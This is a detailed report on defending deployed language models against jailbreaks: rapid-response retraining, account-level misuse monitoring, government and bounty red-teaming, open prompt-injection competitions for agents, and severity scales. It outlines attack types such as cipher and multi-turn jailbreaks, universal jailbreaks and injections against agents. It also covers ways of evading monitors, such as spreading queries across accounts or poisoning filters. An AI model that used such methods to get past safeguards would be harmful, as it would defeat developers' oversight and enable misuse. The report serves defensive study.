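Labels from the synthetic data worked about as well, and they do not require anyone to judge a finished answer, because the developer asks a helpful-only model for either harmful or harmless text and so knows roughly what it will get. If the developer repeated this with each new model, the training data might keep pace with the guarded model even if human reviewers could not.

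No published test pairs a classifier with a model several generations ahead of it. Anthropic has avoided this gap by rebuilding its classifiers from newer small models. For some of its strongest models, it also runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation, when speed matters less. A harmful answer may already have reached the user by then, but Anthropic can still investigate the account and improve the faster classifiers.

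### What a developer has to rebuild

The constitution and the process that turns it into training data have outlasted the original pair of input and output classifiers. Anthropic has used the same kind of synthetic data to train input classifiers, exchange classifiers and probes, and has rewritten the constitution's rules to suit different harms. The experts who helped rewrite the biology rules can also contribute to the next version, whatever kind of model enforces it.

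The finished components are less durable. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has to retrain its probes for each new model. The attack examples also go out of date, though a developer can add new ones at the augmentation stage without changing the rest of the process.

Thresholds need to change with the model, its users and the developer's priorities, so two companies couldn't simply copy each other's settings even if they had the same classifier. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing something dangerous.

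Retraining also doesn't fix the weakness of judging each exchange separately. The AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 succeeded against such classifiers but triggered a very large number of flags, so the institute recommends monitoring across many interactions.

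## Rapid response and misuse threat intelligence

Developers design classifiers to block jailbreaks from the day a model launches. The alternative is to assume that some jailbreaks will get through and prepare to respond quickly. When the developer notices a new jailbreak, it generates variants, retrains the filter to block them all, and acts against the accounts involved.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach after attackers publicly broke strong new defences within hours of their release. It also introduced a benchmark to test how much a defence can learn from very few examples.

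### Learning from one example

The benchmark uses six kinds of attack. Some build up to a harmful request over several turns, some put it in a cipher, and others ask the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The benchmark gives the defence one or more successful examples of each kind. It then tests the defence on the same kind of attack with different harmful requests, and then on altered versions of the attack. For example, a defence given requests in a Caesar cipher is later tested on requests in Morse code.

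One example is too little to train on, so every defence in the study starts with "proliferation". A language model summarises how the example works and then writes up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

- retrain the model that screens prompts (guard fine-tuning)
- have a language model write text patterns to block
- train a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
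- show the screening model the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt
- add a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each attack, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on familiar attacks and more than 15 on altered ones, with very few extra refusals of ordinary prompts. Text patterns also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from proliferation, which generates variants of the example attacks. Without these variants, attacks of both types succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

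These results cover only the repair. The benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, which is often the hardest part. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it.

### From a customer's complaint to a new filter

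Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that has done this work in a commercial product since April 2026. It updates a small classifier that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, uses to screen its clients' chatbot traffic. One of the threats it handled was requests for help with gambling, a topic missing from the classifier's training. The process had four steps:

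1. Such gaps usually come to light through customers, such as a bank that notices requests getting through. Sangfor's security team confirms the problem and collects at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours of staff time.
2. Several language models spend about five hours writing some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The harmless ones stay on the same topic, for instance by discouraging gambling, so the classifier cannot succeed by blocking every mention of it.
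3. Over about three hours, the system checks the examples and discards many that the current classifier already handles well.
4. It trains a new classifier on these examples and those from earlier rounds, which takes about six hours. The new version replaces the old one if it does well on the new threat and has not become much worse on earlier ones.

After this update, the classifier caught 99% of harmful gambling requests, up from 43%, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in languages with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in those languages too.

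Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three published attacks not used in training. Its scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, rose from 71–82 out of 100 to 92–97, so it had evidently learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic. But two of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges. The 16 hours are counted from when staff begin confirming a threat and exclude the time the threat went unnoticed.

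### Noticing what is new

Automatic detection usually relies on new attacks looking unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and then learns from them. In the paper's own tests on ten known jailbreak methods, the filter recognised 96% of unfamiliar attacks. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two new categories of misinformation, it flagged nothing, because the harmful text looked like ordinary text.

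One system groups conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) instead monitors the overall distribution of a classifier's scores for changes. The method detected real jailbreaks inserted at a known point in an artificial stream of traffic, but the paper did not test it on a natural change. Both methods suit jailbreaks that many people use, but someone who uses a private jailbreak a few times a week might never produce a group of 30 conversations or a detectable change in the scores.

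User reports are another source of information, although they are rare and often wrong. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, turn such reports into written rules and limit how much the system trusts a rule with little evidence behind it. If later cases have supported a rule s times and contradicted it c times, its confidence score is

Conf = the lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

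The method scores each rule with a cautious estimate of how often it will be right. With δ set at 5%, a rule that has never been contradicted scores about 0.22 with one supporting case and about 0.76 with ten. The method still worked when 20% of the reports were wrong. Kim and colleagues tested it mainly on privacy and harmful agent tasks, where a user may want the system to improve, but someone who has just jailbroken a model has no reason to report it.

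### Letting a defence update itself

Some defences learn without retraining any model. The system built by Le and colleagues writes a rule after each harmful failure, and it gained most of its benefit early. In one test, the X-Teaming attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with rules learned from the first 100 requests and then frozen, and 9.4% with continued learning. The rules can also be too broad. A set learned from 11 harmful episodes made a model refuse 5.1% of harmless tasks on another test, up from none.

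*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, as Self-RedTeam does, but first gives the attacker strategies from published jailbreak papers. The defender could then learn to resist some attacks before anyone uses them on a real service.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the update process. It searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to its knowledge bases. When its output check catches a jailbreak that its input check missed, it saves the prompt as a candidate for future updates, but it learns nothing from a jailbreak that both checks miss.

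Automatic learning also gives attackers a new target. If they can get false examples into the training data, they could teach the filter to ignore a real attack or to block harmless users. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly for this reason. Two hours of staff time per threat seems reasonable for that protection, at least while a developer faces only a few new threats a week.

### How much misuse happens before the fix

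The number of harmful uses that succeed before a fix is the daily rate multiplied by the time to detect and repair the problem. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak successfully 40 times a day, and the developer takes 3 days to detect it and 2 to fix it:

40 × (3 + 2) = 200 harmful uses

If the repair takes 16 hours, as in Sangfor's faster rounds, about 147 uses succeed. Even with an instant repair, 120 would succeed. Once a developer has automated the repair, it can prevent more uses by improving detection than by speeding up the repair further.

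Whether 200 uses are tolerable depends on how much harm each one can do. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, responding faster does not help, because at this rate a use succeeds every 36 minutes. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster, 200 uses carry an 18% risk, and a total response time of one day would lower it to about 4%. Peng and colleagues likewise expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage, or when serious harm takes a long series of exchanges.

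The repair will also be incomplete. If it reduces success fifteenfold, as in the tests on altered attacks, and people keep trying at the same rate, between two and three uses a day will still succeed, or another 200 in about 75 days.

Attackers can also look for a new jailbreak when the old one stops working. An attacker who needs 10 hours to find each jailbreak and can then use it for 5 days has a working one about 92% of the time. If each search takes 100 days, that falls to about 5%. Rapid response therefore adds little to a defence that is easy to break, so developers still need to make jailbreaks much harder to find.

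### Monitoring accounts over time

The 200 uses could come from 100 curious people who each try the jailbreak twice, or from one person working steadily. At 40 uses a day, that person would have 100 harmful answers halfway through the third day, before the developer had noticed the jailbreak.

A classifier that judges a single exchange has to decide immediately, using only the text of that exchange. A system that monitors an account can combine weak evidence from many exchanges, such as repeated rewordings of a refused question or a series of innocent-looking questions that together describe a weapons project. It can also detect an automated search for jailbreaks, such as the AI Security Institute's, from the flags the search triggers. Because monitoring doesn't have to delay answers, it can use slower models and human investigators.

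Le and colleagues provide some evidence that context helps. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded 87.8% of the time against GuardAgent, a defence that checks one proposed action at a time, and 17.8% of the time against their system, which uses the same model but judges whole episodes. But their system also learns from its failures, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of seeing the whole episode.

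Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes misuse that is hard to see without looking across many accounts. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly to train their own models on its answers. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, and many of the individual exchanges may have looked like ordinary use. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so banning accounts one at a time would have done little to stop the collection.

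### From a banned account to a better safeguard

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts, and then use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

In a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic's staff summarised each account's activity and compared the accounts. They concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as the difference between low-risk and high-risk actors. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and expanded its activation probes to cover the warning signs it had found. It did not report a measurement of how much these changes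 helped.

A ban stops only the people Anthropic already knows about, whereas better detection may also catch others who work the same way. The finding about orchestration also gives investigators a reason to stop treating crude code or basic questions as signs of low risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described both a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware and a large extortion operation that used the company's coding agent.

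By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that, apart from one distillation case, none of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards, the shorter time those models had been available, or undetected misuse could explain this. Threat reports are good evidence of how people misuse models but poor evidence of how often, since they contain only the cases investigators found.

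When an operation uses models from several developers, each developer sees only part of the work, as two OpenAI reports from 2025 show. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors apparently from China who used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American developer in connection with a surveillance operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, whose operators asked ChatGPT for video prompts that they seemed to intend for other companies' models. A ban from one service may also just send the user to another.

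### Preventing catastrophic misuse without robust models

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that monitoring might let a developer prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4. They reasoned that an attacker who needs hundreds of answers has to escape detection every time.

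For biology, they proposed removing the dangerous material from the main model's training data and offering a separate model with that knowledge to users who prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several different monitoring models would check the traffic. Experts would review the most suspicious queries, and the developer would ban anyone caught and report suspected bioterrorists to the authorities.

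Suppose the developer can afford to have people review 0.1% of queries, and that this is enough to catch each harmful query with a probability of just 5%. The chance of catching someone who needs 100 queries is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If each query from a legitimate user has a 0.1% chance of being reviewed, a user who sends 100 queries has about a 10% chance of having at least one reviewed. That would be far too high for automatic bans, but it may be acceptable when an expert reads the query before anyone acts.

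The chance of detection depends on how many queries the attacker needs. It falls to 79% with 30 queries and to 5% with one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought biological weapons would require many exchanges, but they acknowledged that a few excellent answers might be enough. More capable models could make that more likely. An agent can also carry out a long project after a single request, although the developer can monitor each step.

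The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance of detection. Suppose half of all attackers have a jailbreak that the monitors never catch, and the other half face a 10% chance of detection on every query. The average detection rate is still 5% per query, but the system catches only about half of the attackers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose using several kinds of monitor to make it less likely that one jailbreak evades them all. They would test the system by asking teams of biology and AI experts to try to get through about 50 varied harmful queries without being caught.

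This test matters because undetected misuse leaves no record. The plan requires shutting down the biology service or strengthening its monitoring if more than three investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open. A low number could mean that few people are trying or that the monitors are missing them, and planted attempts by a red team help show which is true.

Identity checks are another weak point. A thief who takes over a verified scientist's account inherits that scientist's access and history, and the victim may be the first to be banned or investigated. An attacker could also spread 100 queries over 20 accounts. The developer would still have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one query, but on average would detect only four or five of the accounts. The rest could continue unless investigators linked them. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts reported by Anthropic show that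 a determined organisation can obtain accounts in large numbers, but they don't show how many would have passed a passport check.

Privacy is harder to protect as monitoring covers more people. A separate biology service affects a fairly small group, but monitoring for cybercrime would have to cover everyone on the main service. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that privacy concerns might block such broad monitoring. They suggest removing some personal details before review and telling users that queries to powerful models are not private. A company with confidential code, or a journalist investigating a government, might reasonably refuse those terms.

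Their approach to cybercrime allows many more failures, because they expected AI to increase damage mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper. By their rough estimate, keeping harmful queries below 100,000 might be enough to keep damage below $100 million. The assumption about labour now looks weaker, because some models can carry out a simulated network attack on their own, so one undetected session might cause serious damage.

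### What remains useful after an attack ends

Details that identify a particular operation, such as account names, internet addresses and the wording of prompts, lose their value fastest because the attacker can change them once a ban reveals that the developer knows about them. Linking these details still matters in an active investigation, but investigators can learn little about a new group from last year's list.

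Attack samples stay useful for longer as tests, because they can show whether an update has reopened an old gap. Sangfor trains each new classifier on examples from every earlier round, and the score on the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, stayed at about 96 through five further updates.

The process that turns a sample into a tested filter is much more durable. Ming and colleagues used the same process for three new jailbreak techniques and three new kinds of harmful content, and repeated it with different underlying models. The process could also improve as language models do, because a developer can replace the model that generates variants without rebuilding everything else. In Peng and colleagues' tests, generating variants with the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced attack success by about 40% for the best defence, though the improvement was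 not steady.

Fast updates also need reliable engineering. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. They recommend testing the whole system and keeping human red-teamers, because a developer that relies only on synthetic tests may tune its safeguards to those tests.

Analysts' skills should stay useful when models change because criminals, propagandists and spies keep many of the same aims. An investigator who knows how an influence operation works can recognise it when it returns with new accounts or a different model. Some of this knowledge will need regular updating, as Anthropic's finding about technical skill shows, and AI systems may take over much of the routine sorting. People will still have to decide whether the evidence justifies banning someone or contacting the police, particularly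 when the same activity could be legitimate research.

Arrangements for sharing intelligence could last longest, because they don't depend on any one attack or safeguard. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes an agreement among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the agreement, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. Some leading developers, such as xAI, are not members. Those that are members need clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law allows them to share. Meserole also wants the government to clarify when information that companies give it voluntarily might become public.

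## Outside red-teaming, bug bounties and public challenges

Rapid response cannot start until somebody notices a jailbreak. Developers would rather hear about it from a tester than discover it in a misuse investigation, so they invite outsiders to attack their models. Government institutes test models before release, bounty programmes pay selected researchers for the jailbreaks they find, and open competitions let almost anyone try.

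### Government testing before release

The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both are publicly funded, and companies take part voluntarily. The UK institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. It cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, so it passes its findings to the developer.

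These testers see far more than a customer does. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both bodies prototypes of its classifiers, details of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, and live classifier scores. It also supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also use the unprotected model to measure how much harmful detail a jailbreak had recovered.

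OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the institute's tests of its biology safeguards. OpenAI let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning and turned off account bans so they could keep testing after being flagged. From May to August 2025, the two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

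The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained classifiers in response to some of them, but others concerned the product around the model, including settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked. Testing the model alone with a list of prompts would have missed those. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

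A finding can also lead to more than a patch. When government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak against Anthropic's early classifiers, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness. The jailbreak is perishable, but the redesign should also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The institute's work on GPT-5.6 in 2026 followed the same cycle, but the results were less reassuring because it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared not to lower its scores on public tests of offensive hacking, so an attacker would have had a model with nearly its full capability.

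Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. They looked for attacks that produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI used longer cyber tasks to identify the most serious attacks. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything these organisations found before launch. It claims less about the institute's findings, saying only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks.

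Outsiders cannot always check such fixes. After the institute broke the safeguards on the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers often change safeguards right up to launch.

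### Paid bounties for selected researchers

For decades, software companies have paid outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic adapted the idea to test the prototype of its constitutional classifiers. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, and 183 took an active part. They had to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions.

Payment depended on how many of the ten questions a participant's jailbreak got the model to answer, up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and no participant found one. When they required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant got answers to more than six questions.

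Anthropic traced one apparently successful report to an error in the surrounding software, which could release up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The finding was still useful because a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. Anthropic's goal makes sense if the main danger is a novice who needs help at every step, but an expert might need only one missing answer. The programme did reward partial success, so Willison's objection applies more to the headline that nobody had found a universal jailbreak than to the payments.

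### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration system to everyone for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out those who didn't. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

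Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and rework the prompt for some questions. The other two did not meet its definition. The company paid all four winners a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, though nearly all participants earned nothing.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them to block successful attacks.

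The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Even a low error rate matters when only a few people get near the end, so the company regraded the submissions of the two participants who passed seven questions but not the eighth.

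### What thousands of hours without a jailbreak can show

The bounty ended with no universal jailbreak and the public challenge with one, but this does not show that the bounty's prototype was more robust. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate of the effort in the bounty was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

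P(none) = e^(−λT)

At the public challenge's rate of one in 3,700 hours, the expected number for the bounty, λT, is 4,720 / 3,700, or about 1.28. The chance of finding none is about 28%, so the two results are compatible with equal robustness. The prototype was probably harder to break, because it refused so many harmless requests, but the hours alone aren't enough to show this.

The calculation also assumes that every tester's hour is equally productive, which is hard to believe given the 2026 results. The institute broke GPT-5.6 within hours. Before Claude Fable 5 launched that June, the US government, the institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company expected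 that someone eventually would.

Fable 5 may well have been harder to break, given its wide safety margin. But the statement gives only the total hours of testing, without separating expert attackers from other testers. We might learn more about Fable 5 from a hundred hours of testing by the team that broke GPT-5.6 than from several thousand by people with less skill or access.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a reported narrow jailbreak. Because it could not verify nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone. The company argued that the jailbreak exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The two sides had no agreed scale for rating a real but narrow jailbreak, and the long search for a universal one, which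 had found none, did not help them decide how serious this one was.

### Open competitions

The AI Security Institute also sponsors competitions on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, whose other sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The competition tested agents, models that can act through tools, in 44 simulated jobs such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. Participants tried to make each agent break the rules it had been given.

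Participants could attack through conversation, as in a jailbreak, or through prompt injection. They did not know which of 22 models they were attacking. An automated judge assessed each submission, and government experts could review appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The success rate was only 3.4%, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation. Conversational attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for prompt injections, so the overall total is a poor measure of jailbreaks alone. The sponsors paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack.

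The organisers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most agents broke nearly all their rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private and update it through later competitions, which would make it harder for developers to train their models on it.

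The competitions have continued as the models have changed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models, mostly newer ones, and produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the developer Reflection, states that Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents.

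Most of this later work concerns prompt injection, so it provides little evidence about misuse by a model's own user. Still, the organisers can reuse the platform, judging process and community of participants to test for jailbreaks, as they did with the conversational attacks in 2025.

### Access that can be withdrawn

By May 2026, voluntary testing in the United States looked well established. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. It had also just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American developers now took part but that CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

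In June a presidential order asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided the testing among several national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Later that month, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests.

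The UK institute's position proved less secure. Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched in September 2026, and said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

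In October the UK's AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A good relationship with a developer may therefore not be enough if the developer's own government objects.

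The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget.

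When a testing body stops publishing, the public has to rely on companies to report the body's findings. In June, for example, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have reported their view accurately, but a company has more reason to publicise praise than criticism.

### Who gets to test, and what they may say

A developer's choice of testers also affects the results. For ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI used 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that they submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. Biologists can recognise a dangerous answer but may know little about jailbreaking. A skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell a working protocol from one that is plausible but wrong. The institute's team for the OpenAI tests had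 both kinds of expertise.

Bounty terms restrict the pool of researchers further. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examines OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

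Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, because publishing it could help someone build a weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify after the developer fixes the weakness, particularly for a general description that leaves out the prompts. The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public.

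Both have ties to this work, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself. But they quote the terms directly and point to at least one researcher who was interested but objected to signing. If many good attackers stay away, a bounty that ends without a winner is weaker evidence of robustness. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement but pays nothing.

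### Whether human testers will stay useful

Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective as models overtake them. Software already does some of this work. By September 2025, government testers had built systems that improve an attack step by step, and one of these systems had turned a weaker jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one.

For now, expert teams find jailbreaks that a developer's automated search misses. OpenAI ran a huge automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, yet the institute found them in every round. This shows that OpenAI could not have replaced these outside experts with more of its own computation, at least not at any scale it had tried. It doesn't show that people outperform machines, because the experts may have used automated tools too.

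CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests how the two might be combined. Its testers, with help from ChatGPT Agent, found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit. They then combined these flaws with an attack on the agent itself, which would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

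Automation will probably take over writing and varying prompts first. Testers should keep the job of deciding which part of a product to attack for longer, because the weakness may lie in a setting or ordinary software that a prompt-searching program never examines. Testers will also have better models to use as the targets improve, provided that developers or governments keep supplying them.

### What remains after the fixes

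The attacks themselves soon stop working. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many of the known jailbreaks held by the bounty platform 0DIN worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the suspension interrupted testing, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in jailbreaks.

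The testers' knowledge lasts longer, because OpenAI's regular testers carry it from one launch to the next. Some of it also applies to other harm domains. For example, OpenAI used lessons from red-teaming its biology safeguards when it built protections for agents.

Contracts and technical arrangements for access are reusable too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built testers an interface that behaved like the real product but also showed how the classifiers responded. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. A new team would have to negotiate and build all of this before it could start testing, which might take most of the few weeks available before a launch.

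Trust takes longer to build than any of these. Anthropic's work with the two governments began with consultations and developed into regular access over about a year. A company that hands over an unprotected model and a list of its safeguards' known weaknesses needs to trust that neither will leak. The relationship can last through any number of new models and attacks, but it does not guarantee access to the next model, as the UK institute found with Mythos 5.1.

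## Reporting jailbreaks and rating their severity

Invited testers report what they find directly to the developer's staff. Anyone else who discovers a jailbreak needs a way to reach the people who can fix it, and those people need to know how urgent the fix is. A developer might retrain a classifier on its usual schedule after a minor jailbreak, but restrict access to the model after a dangerous one. Software companies have had procedures for reporting and rating flaws for decades, and several groups are now adapting them to jailbreaks.

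### How software companies handle reported flaws

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company and typically waits a few months before publishing it, so that the company has time to release a fix. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has accepted reports since 1988. It arranges fixes with all the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

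The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. It gives software makers, security teams and regulators a common reference point, but a high score is not enough to decide what a company should fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Organisations that use it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, which leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system.

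A jailbreak's severity rating has the same limitation, but the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for signs that people are using the jailbreak and combine that evidence with the rating.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. According to Quartz (2026), it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes:

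- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
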